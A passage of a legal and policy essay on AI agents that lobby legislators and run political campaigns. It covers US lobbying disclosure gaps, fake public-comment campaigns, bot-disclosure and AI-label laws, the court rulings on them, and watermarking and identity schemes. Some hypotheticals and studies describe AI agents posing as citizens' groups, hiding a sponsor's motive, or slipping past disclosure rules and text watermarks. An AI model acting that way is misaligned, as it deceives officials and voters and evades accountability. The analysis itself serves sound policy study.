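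The definition of a lobbying contact has exceptions. One is for written comments in a public proceeding, which make up half of the lobbying agent's work, so the agent could file 10,000 comments on a proposed regulation without making a lobbying contact. Another is for articles and broadcasts aimed at the public. The term "lobbying activities" is broader and includes the research and planning behind a contact, so it covers the time an employee spends supervising the agent's letters.

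The last test for registration is the amount of money involved. A company with its own lobbyists need not register if it spends $16,000 or less a quarter on lobbying, and an outside firm need not register for a client that pays it $3,500 or less. Inside Political Law's *LDA's Registration Thresholds Increase for Lobbyist Employers and Lobbying Firms* (2025) notes that these thresholds rose from $14,000 and $3,000, and that the tests of contacts and time usually determine whether registration is required. The next adjustment is due in January 2029.

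The *Lobbying Disclosure Act Guidance* (2025), issued by the Secretary of the Senate and the Clerk of the House, explains the Act's rules. Its examples involve employees, lawyers and chief executives, and it does not say how the Act applies when software makes the lobbying contact. The Secretary and the Clerk receive the filings, but they could not settle the question because they have no power to issue binding regulations. The US attorney in Washington enforces the Act.

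### An example with 40,000 emails

Suppose the trucking firm's agent sends 40,000 emails to congressional offices in three months, about 75 for each member, urging them to reject the bill. The firm pays $20,000 for software and computing. One employee spends two hours of each 40-hour week, or 5 percent of her time, supervising the agent, which costs the firm another $2,000. Nobody else at the firm lobbies.

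The agent is not an individual, so only the employee could be a lobbyist. Even if the law treated all 40,000 emails as hers, she spends only 5 percent of her time on lobbying, far below the 20 percent required. The firm's $22,000 in spending exceeds the $16,000 threshold, but that threshold only exempts low-spending companies that have a lobbyist. It does not require a company without one to register. The firm therefore does not register or publicly disclose the lobbying.

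If people wrote the 40,000 letters instead, at ten minutes each, the work would take about 6,700 hours, enough to occupy 13 people full time for the quarter. All of them would be lobbyists, and the firm would have to register and name them.

Many large companies already employ a lobbyist, which makes the agent's work partly visible. The Secretary of the Senate and Clerk of the House tell registered companies to report all their lobbying expenses, including payments to vendors and the time of employees who are not lobbyists. The company would include the $22,000 in a quarterly total rounded to the nearest $10,000.

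The firm's lobbying report might not mention the bill that the agent worked on. The U.S. Code's *Disclosure of Lobbying Activities* (2021) requires the report to list the issues on which "a lobbyist employed by the registrant" worked, and the houses of Congress and agencies that the firm's lobbyists contacted. If the firm's human lobbyist spent the quarter on fuel taxes while the agent wrote about drivers' hours, the firm could report the money and leave out drivers' hours.

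Suppose instead that the firm pays an outside consultancy $50,000 to run the same campaign. A consultant supervises the agent for two hours a week, as the employee did in the first version, and does nothing else for this client. The 20 percent test measures her lobbying as a share of her work for that client, so her share is 100 percent. The fee is also well above $3,500.

Registration then depends on whether the consultant has made more than one lobbying contact. The statutory test is whether her "services" include such contacts, and someone paid to send emails through software meets that test. But in one example in the official guidance, a lawyer who spends 25 percent of his time for a client on lobbying is not a lobbyist, because he contacts no officials. The consultancy could argue that the same is true of its consultant if the emails carry only the trucking firm's name. The argument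 is weak, because someone who sends letters by machine has still sent them, but the statute does not plainly rule it out. If she telephoned two offices to follow up, she would clearly have made more than one contact, and the consultancy would have to register within 45 days.

A registered consultancy would file a form that names itself, its client and the consultant, identifies the bill and the houses of Congress she contacted, and reports $50,000 in income. The form would not show the number or content of the agent's emails, or that software wrote them. The trucking firm, which has no lobbyist of its own, would not file a form.

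The people who receive the emails may learn no more than the public does. A lobbyist who speaks to an official must identify the client if asked, but the Act requires this in a written message only if a foreign entity is involved. An unsigned email from a domestic company's agent does not violate that rule.

Knowing violations of the Act carry civil fines of up to $200,000, and violations that are also corrupt carry up to five years in prison. But the Act also says that it does not prohibit anyone from lobbying, even someone who has failed to comply, so the agent could keep sending emails while its owner paid the fine.

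These rules also affect how people measure lobbying. *Generative Influence* (Tanglis and O'Grady 2026), a Public Citizen report, cites a count of 13,699 federal lobbyists in 2025. If companies replaced many of those lobbyists with agents, the count would fall even if the amount of lobbying stayed the same.

### State and local laws that count spending

New York's lobbying law would treat the first version of the example differently if the agent wrote to the state legislature. The law defines a lobbyist as a "person or organization" and has no 20 percent test. A lobbyist must register if it expects more than $5,000 a year in lobbying pay and expenses. A company that spent $22,000 on its own campaign would therefore probably have to register, whether it spent the money on salaries or computing.

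Washington State also regulates grassroots lobbying, which means urging the public to contact officials. Anyone who spends more than a fairly small amount on a public campaign to influence state legislation must register as its sponsor, unless someone has already reported the spending. If the trucking firm's agent persuaded 40,000 drivers to write to their legislators, the firm would have to disclose the campaign in Washington, but the federal Act would not require this. State and Federal Communications (2026) reports that a new Denver ordinance will similarly require anyone who spends more than $5,000 a year on grassroots lobbying of the city to register.

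Grassroots campaigns were already a large gap in lobbying disclosure before companies had agents. In *Social Media 'Unlobbyists' Sway Powerful But Dodge Disclosure* (2026), Bloomberg Law reports that federal lobbying revenue passed $5 billion in the first year of President Trump's second term. That figure largely leaves out paid grassroots work, public relations, polling and social media influencers. The statute the Court upheld in *Harriss* (1954) covered at least some artificial letter campaigns, so current law is narrower in this respect.

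### From a lobbying script to an agent

Researchers tested language models as lobbyists before agents could do the whole job. Nay (2023), in *Large Language Models as Corporate Lobbyists*, gave OpenAI's models summaries of bills in Congress and descriptions of public companies, and asked whether each bill was relevant to the company. The better model was right in 75.1 percent of 485 cases, and its predecessor in 52.2 percent. Always answering "no" would have been right in 70.9 percent, so even the better model had only a small advantage over that.

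When a bill seemed relevant, the model also wrote to the bill's sponsor. In its first letter for Alkermes, a drug company, it praised a bill that would have required Medicare to negotiate drug prices. Nay then instructed the model to seek changes that would raise the company's profits and to give broader reasons for those changes. In the second letter, the model still praised the bill but asked that negotiators consider what companies spend on research and marketing. A legislator reading this letter would not have known that Nay had instructed the model to hide its motive.

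The poor first letter is now mainly of historical interest. Nay's script carried out each step in a fixed order and never sent anything. Current agents can read a bill's full text, follow amendments, find the staff member responsible, send the letter and answer the reply. Nay's questions about where to draw the line between human and AI influence on policy, and how to amend disclosure law to match, are now practical.

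In 2020, Sarah Kreps and Douglas Kriner, political scientists at Cornell University, tested whether legislators' offices would answer emails written by AI. They sent about 35,000 emails on six issues to some 7,200 state legislators. Students wrote some of the emails, and GPT-3, an early language model, wrote the others. On three issues, the offices answered both kinds at statistically indistinguishable rates. On the other three, they answered GPT-3's emails less often, by about two percentage points on average.

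The experiment suggests that legislators' offices could not reliably screen out machine-written mail even in 2020, and newer models write much better. It measured replies, which are often routine, so it does not show that the emails changed any legislator's position. Offices also use their mail to judge what constituents care about, so a lobbying agent may gain more from making one company's concern look like many people's than from writing persuasively.

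### Fake comments and AI-written comments

Regulators were receiving fake public comments in bulk well before AI agents. In 2017 the Federal Communications Commission received more than 22 million comments on its plan to repeal net neutrality, the rule that internet providers must treat all traffic equally. New York's attorney general reported in 2021 that nearly 18 million of them were fake. A campaign supporting repeal, funded by broadband companies, had produced about 8.5 million for $4.2 million. Its contractors were supposed to find people who agreed with the message, often by offering them prizes, but several attached the names of real people who had never consented. A 19-year-old student used software to submit 7.7 million comments supporting net neutrality under invented names.

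Three of the contractors agreed to pay $4.4 million in penalties. The attorney general did not accuse the broadband companies of breaking the law, because investigators found that the companies had missed warning signs but found no evidence that they knew of the fraud. A company whose AI agent invented supporters would have no contractor to blame, but it might escape in the same way if none of its employees knew.

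Most of the 2017 comments repeated stock phrases, which helped investigators find them. Language models remove that clue because they can word each comment differently. In 2019 Max Weiss, a Harvard student, submitted 1,001 machine-written comments on Idaho's plan to change its Medicaid programme. They made up more than half of all the comments, and participants in a later test could not tell them from human ones. Weiss told the agency what he had done so that it could disregard his comments.

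A case in Southern California is less clear. In June 2025 the region's air quality regulator rejected, by seven votes to five, rules that would have put fees on new gas furnaces and water heaters. It had received more than 20,000 comments against the rules through CiviClick, a company that advertises an AI-powered platform for grassroots campaigns. A public affairs consultant took credit for the campaign but did not say who had paid for it, according to a *Los Angeles Times* investigation that Government Technology republished as *AI-Generated Comments Swayed California Air Decision*.

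The regulator's staff contacted a small sample of the supposed authors. Five replied, and three said they knew nothing about the comments. Canary Media's *Did fake comments sink SoCal clean heat rules* reports that environmental and health groups have asked officials to investigate.

The republished headline overstates the evidence. Five replies cannot show how many of the 20,000 comments were fake, and the newspaper could not establish how the campaign used AI. CiviClick's chief executive said it had contacted more than half a million people, which means many of the comments may have come from real opponents. The board also had other reasons to hesitate, including a federal prosecutor's threat to sue and residents who objected in person to the cost. But agency insiders said a typical agenda item drew no more than a handful of comments, and they thought the volume of comments had almost certainly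 influenced the vote.

An honest campaign could also burden a regulator. If the trucking firm's agent filed 5,000 technically detailed comments in the firm's own name, a federal agency would have to check them all for significant points, because a court may set aside a regulation if the agency ignored such a point. Agencies can use AI to sort comments, but officials remain responsible for the answers.

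### Proposals for reform

The simplest change would be for Congress to require a company to register once software has sent, say, 1,000 lobbying contacts on its behalf in a quarter, regardless of who supervised the software. That would cover the 40,000 emails in the first version of the example. The company would have to report the number of messages and the bills they concerned, and keep copies. A company might try to avoid the rule by having an employee click "approve" on each email, so Congress would do better to count every message that software composes and the company sends, even if an employee reviewed it.

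Congress could also make companies report what they spend on computing for lobbying. Registered companies should already include this in their totals, but a separate figure would show how much of the work agents were doing. Computing costs alone would be a poor trigger for registration. If each email cost ten cents, the whole campaign would cost $4,000, a quarter of the present threshold.

Some of the wider reforms predate agents. In 2011 a task force of the American Bar Association criticised the 20 percent test and recommended more disclosure of the strategy, polling and public relations work that supports lobbying. A law like New York's, based on what an organisation spends instead of how its employees divide their time, would cover agents without mentioning them. Its threshold would need to be much lower than $16,000 a quarter to cover cheap campaigns.

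Another proposal is for Congress to require a company officer to certify the lobbying report and accept inquiries about the agent's messages. The present forms identify human lobbyists, so when software runs a campaign, officials and journalists may have nobody to question. Most companies could comply easily, but for a company with no human managers, Congress would have to decide whether to accept the name of whoever set it up. Under *Knight*, officials could decline to read the company's letters in any case.

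The main objection to all these rules is that they would burden ordinary people. Agents let a tenants' group or a person with a rare disease lobby as widely as a company does, which Nay listed among the technology's possible benefits. A group that had an agent write to all 535 voting members of Congress twice in a quarter would pass 1,000 contacts. Its volunteers might give up rather than risk a federal fine, which is close to what Jackson feared in *Harriss*. In 2007 the Senate voted 55 to 43 to remove a rule on paid grassroots lobbying from an ethics bill, partly because of similar worries.

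Courts take the objection seriously when no money is involved. In *Calzone v. Summers* (2019), a federal appeals court held that Missouri could not require an unpaid activist who spent nothing on legislators to register as a lobbyist. *Harriss* and later rulings give Congress much more freedom to regulate paid lobbying. A rule could therefore apply only to organisations that both send more than 1,000 automated contacts and spend more than $2,000 in a quarter. At ten cents an email, the tenants' group would spend about $107 and stay exempt, while the trucking firm would have to register.

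Comments to regulators need a different remedy, because the problem is often that they are submitted under false names. In 2021 the Administrative Conference of the United States, which advises federal agencies on procedure, recommended that agencies let people ask to have comments falsely submitted in their names removed or made anonymous. Agencies could also make each commenter confirm an email address. That would catch many comments that use someone else's name without permission, but an AI agent can open and confirm its own email accounts. Proof of identity would be harder to fake, but requiring it would also deter workers who want to criticise their employer anonymously.

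A fairer rule would place the duty on whoever submits comments in bulk. A company or contractor that filed more than 100 comments in other people's names would have to identify its client and keep proof that each person had agreed to the text. The agency could check a random sample and disregard the whole batch if too many people denied writing. Someone who used a chatbot to write a single comment would have no extra duties.

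## Rules that require bots to identify themselves

An AI agent that runs hundreds of social media accounts can mislead thousands of voters about who is talking to them, far more people than the few officials deceived when an agent files comments under invented names. Legislatures have mostly responded by requiring labels. These labels vary in what they disclose, and voters in the delegated campaign would not learn from many of them that a company with a stake in the bill is behind the messages.

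### Three kinds of notice

Suppose the trucking firm's agent opens an account named Valley Parents and posts that Representative Smith voted to raise grocery bills. The law could require a bot disclosure, an AI content label or a disclaimer that names the company.

| Notice on the post | What a reader learns | What stays hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Bot disclosure: "This account is automated" | Valley Parents is not a local parent | Who runs the account, and why |
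| AI content label: "Made with AI" | A model produced the words or the picture | Whether a person checked them, and who sent them |
| Disclaimer: "Paid for by Jones Trucking" | Whose interests the message serves | Whether software wrote it, and how many other accounts the firm runs |

A message can need one notice without needing the others. If an agent drafts an advertisement, it might carry an AI content label but no bot disclosure, because a manager approved it. If an agent reposts newspaper articles that people wrote, its account is automated but the content is not AI-made. The law professor Frank Pasquale argued in *New Laws of Robotics* (2020) that AI systems should not pose as human and should always indicate who made, controls and owns them. On that view, the Valley Parents account would need both a bot disclosure and the firm's name.

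### California's bot statute

California's SB 1001, passed in 2018, took effect in July 2019 as the first law of its kind in the country, according to Perkins Coie's *I Am Robot*. It defines a bot as an automated online account where "all or substantially all of the actions or posts" are not the result of a person. The prohibition, in the California Legislature's *Business and Professions Code section 17941*, applies to someone who uses a bot to communicate with a person in California online and who:

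1. intends to mislead that person about the bot's artificial identity,
2. does so to knowingly deceive the person about the content of the communication, and
3. wants to bring about a sale or "influence a vote in an election".

A user who clearly discloses the bot is not liable.

These conditions would exempt much of the delegated campaign. If Representative Smith did cast the vote, the firm could argue that it deceived readers only about who was speaking, not about the content. It could also argue that it did not intend to mislead anyone, because the agent invented Valley Parents and no manager knew. A prosecutor would have a better case if a manager had seen the account and left it running.

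The firm could also argue that its agent is not a bot under the statute, which defines "person" to include corporations, because the agent's posts are the result of a person, the firm. Although the wording allows this reading, a court would probably reject it because it would exempt almost every bot that a business uses. The statute does not cover the lobbying agent because its letters are meant to influence votes in a legislature, not in an election.

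SB 1001 also has no enforcement provision. Prosecutors would have to rely on California's unfair competition law, which allows penalties of up to $2,500 per violation. That law concerns business practices, so it is doubtful that it applies to political posts. In SB 1001's first six years, officials brought no publicly known case against a political bot.

Assemblymember Lori Wilson tried to strengthen the law in 2025. *AB 410* (2025), an analysis of her bill by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, describes amendments that would have dropped the intent requirement. Anyone who used a bot to communicate autonomously would have had to ensure that it identified itself at first contact and answered truthfully when asked whether it was human. Each violation would have cost $1,000. The amendments also replaced "person" with "human being" in part of the definition,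 which would have closed the loophole for corporations.

The Assembly passed the bill 77–2, but a Senate committee held it in August 2025, according to LegiScan's *CA AB410* (2025). The bill might also have let the trucking firm avoid the duty by having an employee glance at the posts, because the committee understood "autonomously" to exempt bots with some human oversight. Utah and Maine have passed chatbot disclosure laws, but these protect consumers rather than voters.

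### State labels for AI in political advertisements

Many more states regulate AI content in election messages; 28 had such laws by the end of 2025, and most require a label on realistic fake images, audio or video. Wisconsin, for example, requires political committees to state when an advertisement's audio or video contains AI-generated content. California has a similar rule for candidates and political action committees, and that rule remained in force after a court blocked a stricter law, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Judge blocks California law that targeted deepfake campaign ads* (2024). Minnesota makes it a crime to share some election deepfakes.

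Most of these laws would not affect the delegated campaign. They typically apply only when an advertisement shows a real person doing or saying something that never happened, so an agent could publish 200,000 machine-written attacks without labeling them. Many of the laws also apply only in the period shortly before an election, so they would not cover most of a campaign that began a year earlier.

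Matthew Shapanka, a lawyer at Covington, notes in *What State AI Election Laws Mean For The 2026 Midterms* that there are no federal rules on AI in elections and that the states have not reached a consensus. Campaigns and AI developers therefore work under rules that legislators wrote for other problems.

### Federal bills and European law

Senator Dianne Feinstein introduced the Bot Disclosure and Accountability Act in 2018 and again in 2019. It would have directed the Federal Trade Commission to require that social media companies make users disclose automated accounts that imitate people. It would also have banned candidates and parties from using such bots for political advertising and restricted their use by corporations, unions and political committees. Neither version got a vote on the Senate floor. The restriction on corporations would have been hard to defend after *Citizens United*,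 because it would have limited political advertising directly instead of only requiring disclosure.

Later bills have been narrower. In 2024 the Senate Rules Committee approved the AI Transparency in Elections Act, which would have required labels on political advertisements that AI had substantially generated, but the full Senate did not take it up. The GUARD Act, which Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced in 2025 mainly to protect children, would require chatbots to tell users at the start of a conversation and every 30 minutes that they are not human. It could apply to an agent that chats with voters, but not to one that only publishes posts.

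Federal rules already cover agents that phone people using synthetic voices. In February 2024 the Federal Communications Commission ruled that AI-generated voices count as artificial voices under the law on automated calls. Any call that uses a recorded or artificial voice must identify at the start who is responsible for it. So if the trucking firm's agent phoned voters with a synthetic voice, it would have to name the firm, although it can post the same message online without naming anyone.

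The EU requires more under Article 50 of its AI Act, which has applied since August 2, 2026. A later amendment gave generators already on the market some extra months to add machine-readable marks to their output. Developers of AI systems that talk to people must design them so that users know they are dealing with AI, unless this is obvious. A company that publishes AI-written text to inform the public about matters of public interest must label it, unless a person has reviewed the text and someone takes editorial responsibility for it. Text that AI drafts and a person reviews would therefore need no label, but text from the delegated campaign would.

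The EU's regulation on political advertising, which has applied since October 10, 2025, requires political advertisements to name their sponsor and link to a notice with details such as the amount paid. Its definition of political advertising covers messages meant to influence legislation as well as elections, and can include work that a company does in-house. Meta and Google responded by ending political advertising in the EU. Heavy disclosure duties therefore risk pushing AI agents from labelled advertisements to unpaid posts, where officials would find violations harder to detect.

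### When government may compel a notice

A law that makes a speaker add words to a political message compels speech, and American courts generally view such laws with as much suspicion as bans on speech. However, they have allowed several kinds of required notice, so the outcome of a challenge depends largely on which precedent the court thinks is closest.

The right to anonymity rests mainly on *McIntyre v. Ohio Elections Commission* (1995). Margaret McIntyre handed out leaflets against a school tax, some of them signed only "Concerned Parents and Tax Payers". Ohio fined her $100 for leaving out her name and address. The Supreme Court ruled for her 7–2. Justice Stevens wrote that anonymity can protect unpopular speakers from retaliation, and that a writer may want readers to judge an argument without knowing who made it.

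*McIntyre* protects companies much less than it protects individuals. *Bellotti* had already said that government may require corporate advertisers to identify themselves "so that the people will be able to evaluate the arguments". Stevens explained that this reasoning did not necessarily apply to an individual like McIntyre. A bot disclosure reveals no name, so on its face it burdens the speaker less than Ohio's law did.

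The best precedent for requiring bots to identify themselves is a footnote in *Riley v. National Federation of the Blind* (1988). North Carolina had made professional fundraisers tell potential donors what share of past gifts reached the charities. The Court struck down this requirement but added in the footnote that a state could make fundraisers disclose their professional status. "I am a paid fundraiser" and "I am automated" are both short factual statements about the speaker that help a listener decide how to respond. The footnote was not part of the holding, though, and Justice Scalia refused to join it.

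Commercial advertisers have less protection against compelled disclosure. In *Zauderer v. Office of Disciplinary Counsel* (1985), a lawyer advertised that clients who lost would owe no legal fees, without mentioning that they might owe court costs. The Court let Ohio discipline him for the omission. Under *Zauderer*, government may compel "purely factual and uncontroversial information" about an advertiser's terms if the requirement is reasonably related to preventing deception and is not unduly burdensome. Frankfurt Kurnit's *California legislation end of session check in* describes a 2026 California statute that requires a notice when AI-generated performers feature prominently in advertisements. California could use *Zauderer* to defend that statute. An attack on a legislator is not a commercial advertisement, so *Zauderer* would not normally apply.

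*NIFLA v. Becerra* (2018) further limited the notices that governments can require. California required licensed pregnancy clinics, many of which opposed abortion, to tell patients that the state offered free or low-cost abortions. It also required unlicensed centres to state in their advertisements that they were unlicensed. The Court ruled against both requirements 5–4. Justice Thomas observed that an unlicensed centre's billboard saying "Choose Life" might need a 29-word government statement, in as many as 13 languages. Even a true and simple notice can therefore be unconstitutional if it overwhelms the message, which is a real risk for a label on a short post.

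In a separate line of cases, courts apply exacting scrutiny to rules about disclosing who paid for an election message, and they usually uphold those rules. In *No on E v. Chiu* (2023), for example, a federal appeals court let San Francisco require political committees to name in their advertisements both their largest donors and those donors' own largest donors. The boundary between these cases and *NIFLA* is still changing. In January 2026 the same court heard arguments on whether California may require companies to report on climate matters, according to King & Spalding's *Ninth Circuit Hears Oral Argument on California's SB 253 and SB 261* (2026). The court had blocked one of the two statutes during the appeal and left the other in force.

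### Rulings on AI election laws

Judges applied these precedents to AI labels in a series of cases that began with a challenge to California's AB 2839. The statute banned realistic but false audio or video of candidates near an election if it was likely to harm their reputation or electoral prospects. It allowed parody only with a label. In *Kohls v. Bonta* (E.D. Cal. 2025), Judge John Mendez accepted that the state had a compelling interest in honest elections, citing the fake calls in President Biden's voice that told New Hampshire voters not to vote in 2024.

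The judge struck down the law because it reached too far. It punished fakes that hurt a candidate but not those that flattered one, and it let almost anyone who received such a video sue. California could have targeted narrower harms, such as lies about when and where to vote. The Campaign Legal Center's *Kohls v. Bonta* (2025), a brief supporting the statute, had defended the ban on impersonation and the labeling requirement for satire.

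The label had to be so large that it would have filled the screen on many videos. Mendez wrote that a mandatory notice on satire "would kill the joke". That is a good reason to protect Christopher Kohls' parody of Kamala Harris, but it is a weak reason to exempt a trucking firm whose message isn't satire. Mendez also stated that transparency laws that compel speech face strict scrutiny, even in campaign finance. That is too broad, because *Citizens United* and *No on E* both applied exacting scrutiny to notices on political advertisements.

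Earlier that month, he had struck down a companion statute that would have required platforms to remove deepfakes that users reported, according to Bloomberg Government's *Musk-Challenged California Anti-Deepfake Law Struck by Judge* (2025). California appealed in September 2025. *Kohls v. Bonta*, a page by Kohls's lawyers at the Hamilton Lincoln Law Institute, describes the appeal briefs on the platform law. In 2026, the legislature passed changes to a state ban on deceptively altered campaign media and sent them to the governor, according to the California Assembly Elections Committee's *Elections-Related Measures Approved by the Legislature in 2026* (2026).

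Hawaii lost a similar case in January 2026. The Volokh Conspiracy's *Hawaii Deceptive Election-Related Deepfake Disclaimer Requirement Struck Down* (2026) reproduces much of Judge Shanlyn Park's ruling for the Babylon Bee, a satirical website. Hawaii required a label throughout a video, in text at least as large as any other text in the video, and sometimes a citation to the original recording. Park held that the state had not shown why fact-checking, voter education and existing laws against defamation and election fraud would not be enough. She also found the law too vague, because it punished people for disregarding a "risk" of changing votes without requiring any actual harm.

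Montana required labels on AI-generated advertisements that ran within 60 days of an election and depicted a candidate with intent to injure the candidate's reputation or deceive voters, according to MediaPost's *Montana Deepfake Law Likely Unconstitutional, Judge Rules* (2026). Lutey (2026), in *Federal court blocks Montana's AI campaign ad law*, reports that in September 2026, during an election campaign, Judge Susan Watters barred the state from enforcing the law against one political committee and the former legislator who coordinated its advertising. The order protects only them and is not a final ruling on the statute.

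Minnesota's law has survived for procedural reasons. MediaPost's *Judge Narrows Musk's Challenge To Minnesota Deep Fake Law* reports that a judge rejected an argument by X Corp., Elon Musk's social media company, that a federal statute protecting platforms overrode the law. The judge later found that X had not shown the law could harm it, according to Law360's *X Corp. v. Ellison*. Neither ruling decided whether the law violates the First Amendment.

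The laws that failed in California, Hawaii and Montana all depended on whether content was deceptive or damaging to a candidate, which required officials to judge political messages. A disclosure rule that applied to every automated account would not require that judgment. The EFF objected to AB 410 in a letter, arguing that requiring all bots to identify themselves, and not only deceptive ones, serves no significant interest and violates the First Amendment. The California committee called both points debatable and answered that the bill left a bot free to discuss any subject as long as it identified itself. Legislators still face a tradeoff, because a rule confined to elections singles out political speech, while a general rule also covers bots that post weather reports or poetry.

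Cases on automated telephone calls suggest a way to defend some bot disclosure rules. California required a live person to introduce a recorded call and ask for consent, and a federal appeals court upheld this in *Bland v. Fessler* (1996). Another court upheld a similar Minnesota law in *Van Bergen v. Minnesota* (1995), even though the challenger was running for governor. Both courts relied on the state's interest in limiting the intrusion of a ringing telephone. The same interest could justify a disclosure rule for agents that call, text or privately message people, but not one for public posts.

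### Lamo and Calo's objection

Even a rule that requires only a brief, neutral bot disclosure has to be enforced, and in *Regulating Bot Speech* (2019), Madeline Lamo and Ryan Calo of the University of Washington warned that enforcement could expose anonymous human speakers. Suppose a woman posts about truck safety a hundred times a day under a false name because she fears her employer, and an official accuses her of running an undisclosed bot. The obvious way to prove she is human is to reveal who she is. *McIntyre* would protect her from a law that demanded her name, but an accusation under a bot law could still lead her to reveal it.

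Many accounts flagged as bots would belong to people, because most accounts do. Meta estimated that about 3 percent of Facebook accounts were fake in late 2024, according to the California committee. If 3 percent of a million accounts were undisclosed bots, a detector that classified 95 percent of both bots and people correctly would catch 28,500 of the 30,000 bots, but it would also flag 48,500 of the 970,000 people. Almost two-thirds of the flagged accounts would belong to people. Detection is probably worse in practice. The committee cites research in which platforms failed to detect or remove accounts set up by bots built on AI models.

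Lamo and Calo also thought that a mandatory label could ruin expression that depends on doubt about who is speaking. Horse_ebooks, a popular Twitter account, seemed to be a malfunctioning spam bot until 2013, when its followers learned that a person had been writing the posts as an art project. Oakland Privacy, a campaign group that opposed AB 410, was concerned about whistleblowers, whom it expected to use bots to publish information. It preferred SB 1001's focus on deception.

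One reply is that the government, not the accused, should have to prove that an account is automated. Courts already handle a similar problem when companies sue anonymous critics. In *Dendrite v. Doe* (2001), a New Jersey court refused to let a company unmask a critic until it had produced evidence for each part of its claim. A judge could likewise require the government to produce payment records or server logs before ordering anyone to reveal a name. That would protect the woman in the example only if she found out about the accusation and could afford a lawyer.

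Another reply is to impose the duty only on companies. An investigator could examine the trucking firm's software bills and the agent's log and find the Valley Parents account without asking any individual to prove anything. This answers most of the objection, since a company has a weak claim to anonymity and no personal safety to protect. But the investigator must first suspect the firm, and an unlabelled account provides little reason for suspicion.

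### Technical ways to identify bots and people

Engineers have proposed several ways to make notices easier to check, the simplest of which is a platform label. On some social networks, the owner of an automated account can mark it as a bot, and the platform shows the mark beside the account's name. Meta and Google have asked political advertisers to declare certain realistic AI-made images, audio and video, and the companies add a notice when advertisers do. These labels cost almost nothing, but they depend on honest disclosure, and an agent that invents a parents' group will not disclose that it is a bot.

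Provenance marks attach information to the content itself. Under the C2PA standard, which Adobe, Microsoft and other companies developed, an image generator writes a record of how it made a file, computes a digital fingerprint of the file, and signs both with a secret key. A viewer's software can check the signature to detect later changes to the file. The record is lost if someone takes a screenshot or a platform strips out the metadata. Most human-made images also have no record, so a missing one doesn't show whether AI generated the image.

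Text has no file to carry such a record, so developers hide a statistical pattern in the words. John Kirchenbauer and colleagues described one method in 2023. Before the model picks each token (a word or part of a word), the software uses the preceding token to divide the vocabulary at random into "green" and "red" halves, and then makes green tokens somewhat more likely. A reader notices nothing. A detector that knows the rule counts the green tokens, G, among the total, T, and calculates:

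z = (G − T/2) / √(T/4)

Ordinary text should be about half green, which gives a z near zero. If 130 of 200 tokens are green, z is about 4.2, which would happen by chance in roughly one of every 90,000 ordinary texts. If 26 of 40 tokens are green, the proportion is the same but z is only 1.9, which would happen by chance in about one of every 35. The method is therefore unreliable for short posts. Someone can also weaken the pattern by having another model paraphrase the text, or avoid it by running an open model without the watermark.

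The California Legislature's *California AI Transparency Act* (2024) requires large providers of generative AI to offer detection tools and ways to mark output. A later amendment moved the deadline to August 2, 2026, according to Z107.7 FM's *New AI Transparency and Companion Chatbot Laws going into effect statewide*. The Act covers images, video and audio but not text, so it would not require marks on the written posts in a delegated campaign.

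An agent identifier shows who is responsible for an agent. Alan Chan and colleagues set out the idea in *IDs for AI Systems* (2024), and engineers are developing standards that let automated visitors prove their identity to websites. It might work like this:

1. An issuer checks the trucking firm's legal identity and gives it a digital certificate.
2. The agent signs each message or request with a key linked to that certificate.
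3. The platform verifies the signature and displays the firm's name.
4. If the agent breaks a rule, the platform blocks the certificate or the regulator contacts the firm.

An identifier backed by a certificate naming the firm behind an agent tells readers whom to hold responsible, which a bot disclosure does not. But it works only if the agent presents it, and an agent posing as a human parent will not. Platforms could restrict agents without identifiers, although they would first have to distinguish those agents from people. The certificate might also name a shell company whose owner is secret, and anyone who stole the firm's key could post as the firm.

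Personhood credentials let people prove that they are human, instead of requiring bots to identify themselves. Steven Adler, Zoë Hitzig, Shrey Jain and colleagues proposed them in a 2024 paper. A trusted issuer checks that an applicant is a real person who does not already have a credential, perhaps by inspecting a passport, and stores the credential on the applicant's phone. When a website asks for proof, the phone uses a zero-knowledge proof, a mathematical method that shows the user has a valid credential without revealing anything else, including which credential it is. The phone also generates a different pseudonym for each site, so a site can limit each person to one account, but nobody can link that person's accounts across sites.

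This would partly answer Lamo and Calo, because the woman accused of being a bot could prove she was human without giving her name. But a credential would not show that she had written her posts. A company could pay 1,000 people $20 each to lend it their credentials, which would give its agent 1,000 apparently human accounts for $20,000. People without documents or phones might be unable to speak online, and a government that controlled the issuer could refuse credentials to its critics. A law requiring a credential for political posts would also resemble the permit requirement for door-to-door advocacy that the Supreme Court struck down in *Watchtower v. Stratton* (2002). Platforms could use credentials voluntarily without raising that constitutional problem.

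### What labels do to persuasion and trust

Experiments suggest that AI labels do little to make messages less persuasive. In a study by Isabel Gallegos and colleagues (2025), 1,601 Americans read an AI-written message about a public policy, such as letting colleges pay student athletes. The researchers told some participants that an expert AI model had written it, told others that a human policy expert had, and gave the rest no label. The messages moved opinion by 9.74 percentage points on average. Among those who saw a label, 94.6 percent believed it, but the labels did not significantly affect how far people changed their minds, how accurate they found the message, or whether they intended to share it.

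The result is strong evidence against the idea that an AI label acts as a warning, but the label described the model as an expert, which may have lent it authority, and participants read only one policy argument. Bot disclosure laws target software that poses as a person, such as a neighbour, and the experiment did not test how people react when they discover that deception.

Knowing that a speaker is automated can matter much more in conversation. Xueming Luo and colleagues (2019) studied sales calls to more than 6,200 customers of a financial company. Undisclosed chatbots sold as well as skilled human workers, but telling customers at the start of the call that they were talking to a chatbot cut purchases by almost 80 percent. The effect on voters today may be far smaller, because people have since grown used to talking with AI and taking out a loan differs from forming a political opinion.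 Still, the drop in sales suggests why a company would prefer not to disclose that it is using a bot.

Labels can also mislead. Sacha Altay and Fabrizio Gilardi (2024) showed headlines to 4,976 people in the United States and Britain. Labelling a headline as AI-generated made people think it less accurate and less worth sharing, even when it was true or a human had written it. Labelling a headline false had three times the effect. Participants assumed that AI had written the whole article without supervision, which would be wrong if a person had reviewed the AI's draft. A company that carefully checked its facts and labelled its messages would then lose credibility, while one that skipped the label would not.

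Scott Brennen and colleagues at New York University found a similar penalty in a 2024 experiment on political advertisements. An AI label made viewers think less of the candidate who ran the advertisement, and many people did not notice the label. If only honest sponsors use labels, readers may also conclude that a person made everything without one.

Research on sponsors gives better reason to expect that a notice will help. Travis Ridout, Michael Franz and Erika Franklin Fowler (2015) found that attack advertisements from unknown groups worked better than similar attacks by a candidate, but that revealing the groups' donors removed the advantage. Arthur Lupia (1994) surveyed 339 Los Angeles voters about five complicated ballot measures on car insurance. Voters who knew little about the measures but knew which one the insurance industry favoured voted much like well-informed voters. Neither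 study involved AI, but in both, people used the identity of an interested party to judge a political message.

### The rule most likely to survive, and the most informative one

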